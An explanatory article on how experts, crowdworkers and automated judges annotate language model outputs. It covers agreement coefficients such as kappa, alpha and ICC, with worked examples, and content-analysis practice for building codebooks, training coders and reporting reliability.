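# Annotation of language model outputs by social scientists and psychologists, compared with crowdsourced and automated labels

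## Who annotates model outputs, and how agreement is measured

Annotating a language model's output means reading it and assigning it a label or score according to a stated question or rule. Some annotators are trained in the field the label comes from, such as psychology, psychiatry, political science or communication. Others are crowdworkers, who are paid per task through an online platform and usually lack such training. The annotator can also be another language model working from a researcher's prompt, known as an automated judge. Researchers compare these sources mostly through inter-rater agreement, which is how closely annotators' labels match when they label the same texts independently.

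In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that she lost her job a month ago, hardly sleeps and has become a burden to her family. The model replies that it is sorry to hear this, that losing a job can feel like losing part of oneself, and that a career coach might help her plan what comes next. A clinical psychologist might have to decide whether the reply overlooked a possible sign of suicide risk, since clinicians take talk of being a burden seriously. A crowdworker might have to say whether he would feel understood by it. An automated judge might rate the reply for unsolicited advice on a five-point scale with a description of each point. The psychologist can fail a reply that the crowdworker likes without either making a mistake. Disagreement between two sources of labels is therefore hard to interpret until one knows that both answered the same question.

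Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked experts in communication, crowdworkers and models the same questions. People wrote the supportive messages in their data, but the questions would apply equally well to a chatbot's reply. Some questions are about the content of the text, such as how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Others require a guess about the reply's effect, such as whether it would make the other person feel understood.

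Developers use labels of this kind in initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the assessment of models (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, *Position*, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of several responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. Benchmarks need labels as the reference for scoring a model's answers. In research on the values or empathy of models, the labels are the data. To find out how often a chatbot appeals to tradition, for example, a researcher has to count the responses labelled that way. One careless label among a hundred thousand does little harm in training, but in a benchmark of 200 items it marks a right answer as wrong. A slant that all annotators share, however, will pass into a model trained on their labels.

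People often describe such work as "human-in-the-loop". A person makes or checks at least some of the labels, but the division of labour varies considerably. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators from the platform Prolific labelled quotes, in some conditions with suggestions from a language model. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that helps people reflect, human coders first labelled a sample. A model could then label all 17,930 chat turns only if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two human coders.

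### Coders and respondents

An annotator works either as a coder, who applies a written definition and sets personal opinion aside, or as a respondent, who reports a personal reaction. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that dataset builders should choose one and say which, because a dataset that mixes them neither captures the range of opinion nor follows a single standard.

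In one experiment, agreement between annotators depended heavily on their instructions. Sixty annotators were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of annotators in this group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among many raters and corrects for chance, was 0.20 (0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement). The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and received detailed guidelines. Its agreement was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, a control, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

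The control group, which received only a one-line definition, is the most useful part of the design. Its members disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal feelings, and on much the same posts, which suggests that they too were giving their own views rather than applying the definition. Many annotation tasks for model outputs are similar, giving annotators a term such as "harmful" or "empathic", a one-sentence definition, and a scale. The study looked at hate speech in posts written by people, so the size of the effect may not transfer to chatbot replies. The mechanism should still apply, because annotators without a detailed rule must rely on their own judgement whoever wrote the text.

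Low agreement means different things in the two roles. Among coders, it suggests careless work or a rule that doesn't settle every case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives an example of such a rule. Three PhD students trained in political science coded 100 texts for whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.27. After the codebook (the written definitions and rules that coders apply) was revised, agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. The three coders were the paper's authors and revised the codebook themselves, so some of the gain may come from what they settled among themselves while drafting it. But because the coders and texts stayed the same, the first codebook is the most likely cause of the low agreement.

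Among respondents, low agreement may be the result the researcher was looking for. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic, a difference that a majority vote would have erased. But carelessness also produces disagreement, and with no correct answer to check against, a single agreement coefficient cannot distinguish it from a difference of opinion. Eckman and colleagues compare labelling to answering a survey, where respondents save effort by skipping instructions, taking the first acceptable option, or saying yes regardless of content. In one study they describe, annotators flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive the later the tweets appeared in the sequence. A researcher who wants to report disagreement as a difference of opinion therefore needs further evidence, such as a pattern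 that follows groups of people, or the same person giving the same answer a week later.

Measuring the spread of opinion on a single item also takes many respondents. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues mention used 641 annotators for only 15 examples. Three annotators per response, a common number, are too few to show how opinion is divided in a population.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

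Percent agreement is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the total number of items. It is easy to understand but misleading on its own, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. How often they do depends on how common each label is.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ the proportion expected by chance, then

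κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For two labels, "yes" and "no", the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is the product of the two annotators' "yes" rates plus the product of their "no" rates. Kappa's numerator is the observed agreement above chance, and its denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

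Suppose two coders each label 100 model responses as dismissing or not dismissing the user's feelings. The table shows three invented outcomes, all with 90% agreement.

| Case | Both yes | Both no | Only coder A yes | Only coder B yes | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common label | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Rare label | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
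| Coder B never says yes | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |

In the top row, each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the middle row, each says yes to only 10 responses, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. The drop is reasonable because coders can reach 90% agreement even when one of them has learned nothing about dismissive replies or has not read them, as with coder B in the bottom row.

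In the middle row, at least one coder flagged 15 responses, but both flagged only 5. If the label stands for dangerous advice, that disagreement matters more than the agreement on the 85 harmless replies. Some researchers still see the fall in kappa as a defect of the coefficient, since the coders made no more errors than before. Its real weakness here is that, with so few positive cases, changing one or two labels shifts it a lot. Publishing the full table of counts avoids the dispute over kappa, and sampling more of the rare cases gives a better estimate.

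When positive labels are rare, coders often have high raw agreement but a low chance-corrected coefficient. Nakamura and colleagues applied codebooks for 14 published political science studies to human-written texts. For commercial issues, the three coders agreed on 90.0% of pairwise comparisons, but the coefficient was only 0.372. For fiscal policy, they agreed on 88.0% and the coefficient was 0.734. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, raw agreement exceeded 85% and the coefficient stayed below 0.45. Serious failures are also rare in the output of current models, so the same gap will appear when people annotate them.

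In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object to a subtler flaw in kappa, which takes each annotator's own rate of "yes" as given when it computes chance agreement. Suppose all ten splits in the middle row of the table ran the same way, so that coder A said yes to 15 responses and coder B to 5. Agreement would still be 90%, but the coders would now differ systematically, which should lower their score. Instead, chance agreement falls to 0.815 and kappa rises slightly, from 0.444 to 0.459.

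Their preferred coefficient is Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the whole pool, regardless of item or annotator. Because alpha pools the labels, it does not depend on which coder said yes more often, and it is 0.447 for both the middle row and its lopsided version. It also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which helps when each crowdworker has read only part of the material.

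*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is therefore 0.40. The 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442 = 0.095, which means that 60% agreement was barely better than chance.

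Both coefficients can count small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. In the weighted form of Cohen's kappa, the analyst chooses how much partial credit to give a small disagreement. Studies of empathy ratings often use a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, so a 2 against a 4 counts four times as much as a 3 against a 4. Alpha uses a difference function, which the analyst chooses to suit unordered categories, ranks or numerical intervals. A report of either coefficient is incomplete without its weighting, because the choice can determine whether the data look usable. Hayes and Krippendorff computed alpha for five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale of a candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76 when they treated the scores as ranks and 0.48 when they treated them as unordered categories, because most disagreements were only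 one step wide.

### Scores on a scale and the intraclass correlation

When annotators give scores, many psychologists and clinicians use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. With Vᵢ for the variance between items, Vᵣ for the variance between raters (some are stricter than others) and Vₑ for what remains, a common form is

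ICC = Vᵢ / (Vᵢ + Vᵣ + Vₑ)

That is the form for absolute agreement. The form for consistency omits Vᵣ, so a rater's general strictness does not count as error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) describes ten forms, each with its own assumptions, and tells researchers to state which one they used.

Two raters can rank model responses identically without giving any response the same score. For example, suppose rater A gives five responses empathy scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and rater B scores each one a point lower.

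| Measure for the same ten scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa, squared weights | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.80 |

A study could truthfully report any of these. The correlation is perfect because correlation ignores a constant shift. Whether the shift matters depends on what the scores are for. It cancels out in a comparison of two models if both raters score every response. But if rater A scores one model's responses and rater B scores the other's, the one-point difference between the raters will look like a difference between the models.

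Shifts like this occur among well-trained people. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyses data from two neurologists who classified the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologist from Winnipeg called 56% of the cases certain, while the one from New Orleans called 30% certain. They chose the same class, out of four, for 64 patients (43%).

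The ICC also depends on how varied the items are, which matters when comparing studies. In the table, the one-point difference between the raters is small compared with the spread of the scores, so the ICC for absolute agreement is still 0.83. If rater A gave four similar responses scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5, and rater B again scored each one point lower, it would fall to 0.40. Responses from several good models to the same message tend to be similar, so a low ICC on such a set may reflect that similarity more than disagreement between the raters.

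### The reliability of an average

Researchers seldom use one rater's scores alone. They average several and treat the average as the reference label. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k of them leaves the variance between items as it was and divides the error variance by k. From this follows the Spearman-Brown formula, after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown. With r for the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

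R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single rater with a reliability of 0.40 is not very reliable, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.67, of six 0.80, and of ten 0.87. The statistical case for crowdsourcing is that the average of enough mediocre raters can be more reliable than one good rater.

The reliability of one rater's scores is easy to confuse with the reliability of an average across raters. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of recordings that listeners rated for emotion, reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for the average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.99 when about 33 raters with a reliability of 0.751 are averaged. The higher figure does not show how often two listeners agreed. Hayes and Krippendorff similarly note that Cronbach's alpha, a widely used coefficient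 distinct from Krippendorff's alpha, suits the reliability of an average but does not measure agreement between individuals.

Averaging ratings relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If every crowdworker mistakes a polite tone for empathy, the average of a hundred ratings will be very stable but wrong. The problem is worse with ten runs of one automated judge, since all ten come from the same model. For respondents, the average may also not reflect anyone's view. If half of them rate a reply 1 and the other half rate it 5, the mean is 3, the same as if everyone were indifferent.

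### Thresholds

The most familiar scale for judging whether a kappa of 0.55 is good comes from Landis and Koch, who gave each range of kappa a verbal label so that they could describe the neurologists' results consistently. They offered no evidence for the boundaries and called them "clearly arbitrary". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares their scale with a simplified one by the statistician Douglas Altman and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

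Researchers use different conventions to interpret other coefficients. *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment*, a systematic review, lists Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha. For the ICC, *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures, uses Cicchetti and colleagues' scale, and *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's.

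| Proposed by | Coefficient | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | below 0 poor; to 0.20 slight; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 substantial; above that almost perfect |
| Altman | Kappa | to 0.20 poor; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 good; above that very good |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | from 0.67 acceptable; from 0.80 reliable |
| Cicchetti and colleagues | ICC | below 0.40 poor; to 0.59 fair; to 0.74 good; from 0.75 excellent |
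| Koo and Li | ICC | below 0.50 poor; to 0.75 moderate; to 0.90 good; above that excellent |

An alpha of 0.65 falls below Krippendorff's minimum, while a kappa of the same size is labelled "substantial". An ICC of 0.76 is excellent on Cicchetti's scale but only good on Koo and Li's. Authors also confuse these two scales. For example, the Bangla speech corpus paper credits Koo and Li with the boundaries that the heel-fracture study takes from Cicchetti.

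Even on a single scale, equally accurate coders can receive different ratings. Suppose two coders each find the right label 85% of the time and otherwise err at random. On a yes/no question with both answers equally common, they agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, and kappa is 0.49, which Landis and Koch would call moderate. With ten equally common categories, the same coders have a kappa of 0.69, or substantial. They are just as accurate, but they now rarely choose the same wrong label when both err, and chance agreement falls from 50% to 10%.

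Kumar and colleagues judge crowdworkers and models against how well experts agree on the same task, both overall and on each question. Their communication experts reached a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions about supportive messages. This benchmark is fairer than a universal cut-off because it does not hold a model to a consistency that trained people cannot reach. However, where the experts agree poorly, a model can meet the benchmark with unreliable labels.

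Comparing agreement with a cut-off also requires a margin of error. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1% probability of being below 0.70 and about a 95% probability of being below 0.80, so the data would very likely meet the first cut-off but miss the slightly stricter one. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that testing whether agreement exceeds chance does not help, because data can easily pass that test and still be far too noisy to use.

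### Reliability and validity

Every coefficient above measures reliability, the extent to which other annotators with the same instructions would produce the same labels. Validity is whether the label measures the concept it is meant to measure. Krippendorff points out in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.70.

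Coders can agree closely and still miss the concept they are meant to measure. A rule that calls a reply empathic whenever it contains the word "sorry" would give perfect agreement among coders of any background, and among models. It would pass the reply about the career coach in the example that opens this section, and fail one that asked the user, without apologising, whether she was safe tonight. According to Nakamura and colleagues, mechanical rules such as counting keywords are easy to replicate but lose much of the concept, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgement may capture it better but produce less agreement. A higher agreement coefficient is therefore not always an improvement, particularly if it comes from a codebook that forces doubtful cases into one category.

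Evidence that labels are valid has to come from outside the labels. For a coder's label such as "missed a sign of suicide risk", that evidence might come from a clinician who interviews the user. If the question is whether a reply would make someone feel understood, the obvious check is to ask the person who received it, since three experts and a model may agree closely about how that person felt and still be wrong.

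## How social scientists run an annotation study

Social scientists labelled texts long before language models existed. In their method, content analysis, coders apply written rules to turn newspaper articles, broadcasts or speeches into data. The procedure for a chatbot's replies is much the same, and each step helps prevent a particular error, though most can also introduce a new one. Researchers define the concept, write a codebook, sample the replies, recruit and train coders, and test the codebook in a pilot. The coders then label the main sample independently, someone resolves their disagreements, and the researchers report how many there were.

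### One rule or many opinions

Researchers must first decide whether annotators will work as coders, who apply a set of rules, or as respondents, who give their own views. Röttger and colleagues call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive, and consider neither better in general because the choice depends on what the labels are for. The prescriptive approach suits a content moderation engineer, who needs labels that follow the company's policy even when annotators dislike it. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ needs the descriptive one. A chatbot developer may need coders to check whether the chatbot obeys a rule against taking sides in family quarrels, and respondents to learn whether users find it cold.

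Prescriptive annotation is hard because its rule should ideally settle every possible case, and no rule does. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Writing a rule also means choosing one belief over others, which may leave out the views of people who did not help draft it. The advantage of a written rule is that anyone can read and dispute it.

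In descriptive annotation, the difficulty is finding the right people. Röttger and colleagues cite one project in which women journalists labeled harassment aimed at them. Another compared eight countries and found that people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Annotators from one country would therefore reflect world opinion fairly well on some items and poorly on others.

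Content analysis takes the prescriptive approach, so its steps suit coders.

### From a concept to a rule

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often chatbots take the user's side in personal conflicts, and chooses the label "the response endorses the user's blame of another person". Defining the concept keeps coders from labelling a related quality instead, such as flattery or kindness. But a definition can also be too narrow. This one excludes replies that blame nobody, even though such a reply may take the user's side by advising them to cut off contact.

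Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, separate manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, from latent content, which coders have to interpret. A reply's use of the word "selfish" is manifest, for example, but whether the reply endorses blame is latent. The researcher has to show that different coders interpret latent content alike.

A first draft of the codebook entry might read, "Code 1 if the response endorses the user's blame of another person, otherwise 0." Suppose a user writes that her sister missed their mother's birthday dinner again and is the most selfish person she knows. If the chatbot agrees that the sister is selfish, every coder will choose 1. If it only replies that the evening sounds hurtful, most will choose 0. But coders may disagree if it replies, "It makes sense that you're angry. When someone keeps letting you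 down like this, it's natural to feel that she doesn't care." The draft allows one coder to choose 0 because the reply comforts the user, and another to choose 1 because it confirms, on the user's word alone, that the sister keeps letting her down.

A usable entry has to settle such cases in writing:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The user holds another identifiable person responsible for something bad. Otherwise code "not applicable". |
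| Code 1 | The response states or takes for granted that this person acted wrongly or is at fault. One such statement is enough. |
| Code 0 | The response only accepts the user's feelings ("that sounds hurtful"), reports the user's opinion as an opinion ("you feel she let you down"), or makes the blame depend on an unknown fact ("if she knew the date, that was unkind"). |
| Mixed responses | Code 1 even if the response also offers the other person's side. Record that under a separate code. |
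| In doubt | Strike out every clause that reports the user's feelings or opinions. If the rest still faults the person, code 1. |

In the borderline reply, the coder strikes out the anger and the feeling that the sister doesn't care. This leaves the claim that someone "keeps letting you down like this", so the label is 1. The other lines prevent less obvious errors. Without the "not applicable" option, every conversation in which the user blames nobody would count as a 0, and a chatbot that mostly answers questions about recipes would appear very fair. The line on mixed responses keeps each coder from deciding alone how to weigh one sentence of blame against two balanced ones.

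The rule lets coders agree on what the reply states, but it makes their labels less valid. A counsellor might say the same sentence without meaning to judge the absent sister, and the user might not take it as a judgement. The labels don't measure how the reply affects the user's opinion of her sister.

Eckman and colleagues report that annotators sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. Survey respondents who see only common examples tend to leave out uncommon items. If every example in the blame entry concerned a relative, coders might overlook a reply that faults the user's employer.

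### Sampling the replies and choosing the coders

Unlike researchers who study newspapers, those who study language models generate the text they analyse, so their sample depends on the prompts and models they choose. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) investigated how models respond when a user disputes their answer. They combined 210 questions with scripted objections of different kinds and strengths to create 2,310 scenarios, then ran each scenario on 14 models. An automated judge labelled all 32,340 replies, and humans labelled a stratified sample of 320, spread across models, topics, tasks and types of objection.

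Stratifying the sample keeps one verbose model or one easy topic from dominating it. It can also make a label more or less common than in the full set, so researchers should not take the overall rate directly from the coded replies. Labels can also vary because a model may reply differently to the same prompt. Alnasser and colleagues reran 18 scenarios five times on three small models, and on average 89% to 97% of the labels stayed the same, depending on the model. They did not repeat the test on the larger models.

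The researchers themselves are the obvious coders because they know the concept best. Lombard and colleagues note that some methodologists object, because a scheme that works for its inventors may not work for anyone else. Researchers who hope to find that chatbots take sides may also see it in doubtful cases. Outsiders reduce both problems but need more training, and researchers have to check that they know the field. For *CQA-EVAL*, a study of answers to patients' medical questions, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork for 25 dollars an hour. The researchers checked credentials as far as they could, then ran two pilots in which candidates had to justify ratings that differed widely from the others'.

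People who accept a labelling job may differ from those who don't. Eckman and colleagues imagine a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is keener than most to label photographs of possible violations and quicker to see a violation in them. A precise rule limits this bias when annotators work as coders, but when they answer as respondents the bias directly affects the results.

### Training, the pilot and the trouble with discussion

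In training, coders read the codebook, practise on replies from outside the main sample and compare their labels. This reveals where coders are using their own definitions before those affect the data. The pilot also tests the codebook, since a code that all the coders struggle with probably needs rewriting. Lombard and colleagues describe a separate pilot test during training, followed by a final test that measures the level of agreement to report.

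The two tests need different texts, because a rule that researchers have adjusted until it handles thirty replies may fit only those thirty. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with Atlas.ti*, goes further and wants the instructions written without reference to the texts that coders will apply them to. If coders invent new codes while working, he treats these only as suggestions for the next version of the instructions.

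*I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026) follows this order fairly closely, although its texts are learners' comments on automated feedback, not model outputs. The researchers developed 14 yes/no codes from ten of the comments, using ChatGPT to propose and organise categories, and then froze the codebook. Two research assistants applied it to all 43 comments. Freezing the codebook matters because changing a rule halfway through gives early and late labels different meanings. But the 43 comments appear to include the ten used to develop the codes, so the codebook was already fitted to nearly a quarter of the material.

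Discussion is the most useful part of training, but its effect is the hardest to interpret. Coders who talk through their disagreements usually agree more afterwards, partly because they understand the codebook better and partly because they pick up habits that aren't written in it. Bernts and Hak (1993) examined five passages from transcripts of conversations between a researcher and two coders. They concluded that coders reach agreement partly by learning practical rules that are independent of the instructions, so the apparent success of training may be an artefact. A sample this small can show that this happens, but not how much of the agreement it explains.

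Two coders using the blame entry might agree informally that a sarcastic remark about the sister counts as blame. Their agreement rises, but another team with the same codebook would not know about that decision and would get different results. The team can fix this by writing every such decision into the codebook and then testing it on new replies, ideally with a coder who was not part of the discussion.

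The coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had no training, pilot coding or chance to reconcile their labels, and the researchers warn that the resulting agreement probably understates what a trained team would achieve. Matching untrained coders is therefore a lower standard for a model than matching trained ones.

### Independent coding and adjudication

If two coders discuss each reply before they label it, they produce one joint judgement, so their agreement does not measure reliability. Readers of published studies often cannot tell whether coders worked independently. Lombard and colleagues cite a review of 163 content analyses of news from 1988 to 1993. In about 55% of them, the reviewers could not find out who had done the coding, and about as many did not report whether coders had worked independently or by consensus. More than 80% did not mention coder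 training.

Coders should not see an automated judge's labels either. According to Eckman and colleagues, suggested labels speed up annotation, but annotators can come to trust them too much and leave wrong ones in place. In the study of user disagreement, the second coder saw neither the first coder's labels nor the judge's, so the second coder's agreement with both is independent evidence.

Knowing which model wrote a reply can also bias coders. A coder who believes one company's chatbot is more careful will tend to read its doubtful replies charitably. Researchers therefore blind coders by removing the models' names and shuffling their replies together. The blinding is rarely complete, since a practised coder can recognise a model by its style. Removing headings and bullet points hides the style better, but then coders are no longer judging what users see. It is uncertain how much bias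 blinding prevents, but removing the names takes almost no effort.

After coding, a third person or the coders together choose a final label for each disputed reply, a step called adjudication. Adjudication corrects slips and gives the analysis one label per reply. However, the final labels don't distinguish replies with two reasonable readings from obvious cases, and in a joint discussion the coders may defer to the more senior one. Researchers have to calculate agreement from the labels before adjudication, because afterwards it is always 100%.

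The two research assistants in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* made 602 decisions each (43 comments times 14 codes) and agreed on 573 of them, or 95.2%. For the other 29, ChatGPT generated recommendations based on the codebook. This saves time but lets a model's output influence the reference labels, which would be a serious flaw if researchers later used those labels to score models.

A pooled figure such as 95.2% can hide an unreliable code, and Lombard and colleagues criticise pooling agreement across codes. If all 29 disagreements had fallen on a single code, the coders would have agreed on only 14 of 43 comments for that code (33%), but the overall figure would still be 95.2%. The study avoids this problem by calculating percent agreement and kappa separately for each code.

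Eckman and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish the instructions and examples given to annotators, the exact wording of the questions, and information about the annotators. Even basic reporting is uncommon. Bologna and colleagues reviewed 14 studies with expert annotation and found that only four reported agreement between annotators.

### Scores, preferences and sentences

The same annotators can give different answers about the same text when the form of the question changes. Developers often ask annotators to choose between two responses because they assume people compare more reliably than they score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's dialogue data, each with a conversation and two model responses. Their 33 annotators came from a graduate computer science course and had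 an hour of training. The annotators scored every response from 1 to 5 for quality and, at a different time, picked the better of the two and rated the size of the difference. Two people annotated each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the annotators were more like survey respondents giving their own opinions than coders applying a set definition.

Preferences were no more reliable than single scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 compared with 0.48. The two formats also produced different labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each annotator's two scores into a preference, it matched the same person's direct preference in only 60% of cases. Two different people agreed about as often within a single format (54% with scores and 59% with direct preferences). Of the items on which annotators differed by three points or more in one format, only about a quarter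 were equally disputed in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that scores and preferences measure related but different things. They may be right, but their annotators never repeated the same format, and people also change their minds when they score the same responses twice, so some of the differences between formats could come from that inconsistency. With only two annotators per item, one careless answer can also make an item look disputed. The safer conclusion is that researchers should not treat scores and preferences as interchangeable or assume that either is more reliable.

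Researchers also choose how much text annotators judge at once. Bologna and colleagues collected three answers to each of 100 real patient questions, from physicians, GPT-4 and a Llama model. Three of the study's six physician annotators rated each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table gives the annotators' chance-corrected agreement, with two values for sentences because the researchers scored them in two ways.

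| Question about the answer | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to what the patient asked? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can check a factual sentence on its own, but needs the rest of the answer to judge its relevance. A missing warning is harder still to assess, because the rater has to imagine what a good answer would have included. Raters can apply the blame entry, like correctness, to a single sentence, but they would need the whole text to code whether the reply was balanced.

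The gain in agreement on correctness is probably smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used a form of kappa that does not adjust for how common each label is, and nearly all the individual sentences were correct, so raters who barely read them would also have agreed most of the time.

Rating answers sentence by sentence took about twice as long as rating them whole (460 seconds per answer against 239), although rating three sentences per answer gave much the same result as rating six. Sentence-level rating also changed the ranking. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence, while GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers rewarded the models for writing more. Those raters may also have marked the physicians down for leaving things out, which would be a fair criticism, and one that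 rating individual sentences would miss.

### How many categories

Fine categories capture more detail but are harder for coders to apply. Alnasser and colleagues sorted replies by whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim after the user objected. Two coders, whom they call experts without naming the field, labelled the same 100 replies in a single round. The coders chose the same category for 69% of replies, with a kappa of 0.54. They reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their lower agreement on the categories.

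Much of the disagreement was over degree. In one case, a model had dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 9 November 1989. After an objection, it replied that the Wall had not exactly fallen that day but opened. The reply is labelled "softened", but a coder who looked only at the date could reasonably have chosen "kept".

When Alnasser and colleagues merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", kappa between the coders rose to 0.67. The automated judge improved much more, matching the coders' label on 85.2% of the replies where both coders agreed, up from 44.9%. Some of that increase is automatic, because two categories leave fewer ways to be wrong. The two percentages also seem to cover different sets of replies. The lower one corresponds to 31 of the 69 replies on which the coders first agreed, but no whole number out of 69 gives 85.2%. The merger presumably added replies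 on which the coders had previously differed.

The lower figure is puzzling because the judge matched the first coder on 70.9% of all 320 human-labelled replies, and replies on which two people agree ought to be easier to label. Perhaps the 100 replies included unusually many borderline cases.

Merging the two labels loses information, and here it affects a headline result. The judge labeled models as keeping their claim in 65% of all replies and softening it in another 18%. The 65% depends on a boundary that neither people nor the judge could apply consistently. The combined 83% is better supported, but it no longer distinguishes models that keep their claim from models that soften it.

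### Wording, order and fatigue

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps, which are understanding it, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgement, and matching that judgement to the available options. An annotator can go wrong at each step. Eckman and colleagues recommend wording that a 13-year-old could follow. They also recommend putting any definition in the question, because respondents seldom click on a link to read one. They know of no study that has tested this advice on labelling instructions.

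Experimental evidence directly supports asking annotators one thing at a time. In one experiment, annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, either on one screen or on two. Those with separate screens flagged more tweets of both kinds, and models trained on their labels performed better. The better performance suggests that the extra flags were mostly sound, even though people can be inclined to answer yes to yes/no questions. A coder should therefore answer one question about blame and another about whether the reply offers the sister's side.

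Follow-up questions can bias coders toward negative labels. Survey respondents who find that a "yes" brings more questions learn to answer "no". Similarly, if coders had to paste in the sentence that assigns blame each time they coded 1 for blame, some would gradually code 1 less often. Asking for a short justification of every label removes this incentive but adds work.

Earlier items also affect later ones. Preliminary evidence suggests that a very hateful post makes the next ones seem milder, and annotators may flag less as a session goes on, because they get bored or their standard shifts. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order keeps these effects from falling on the same items every time, but does not remove them. Bologna and colleagues randomised the order of questions but kept the three answers to each question in the same batch, so the physicians did not have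 to switch back and forth between patients. This also let them compare a short answer with two longer ones, which may have contributed to the low scores for the physicians' answers when rated as a whole.

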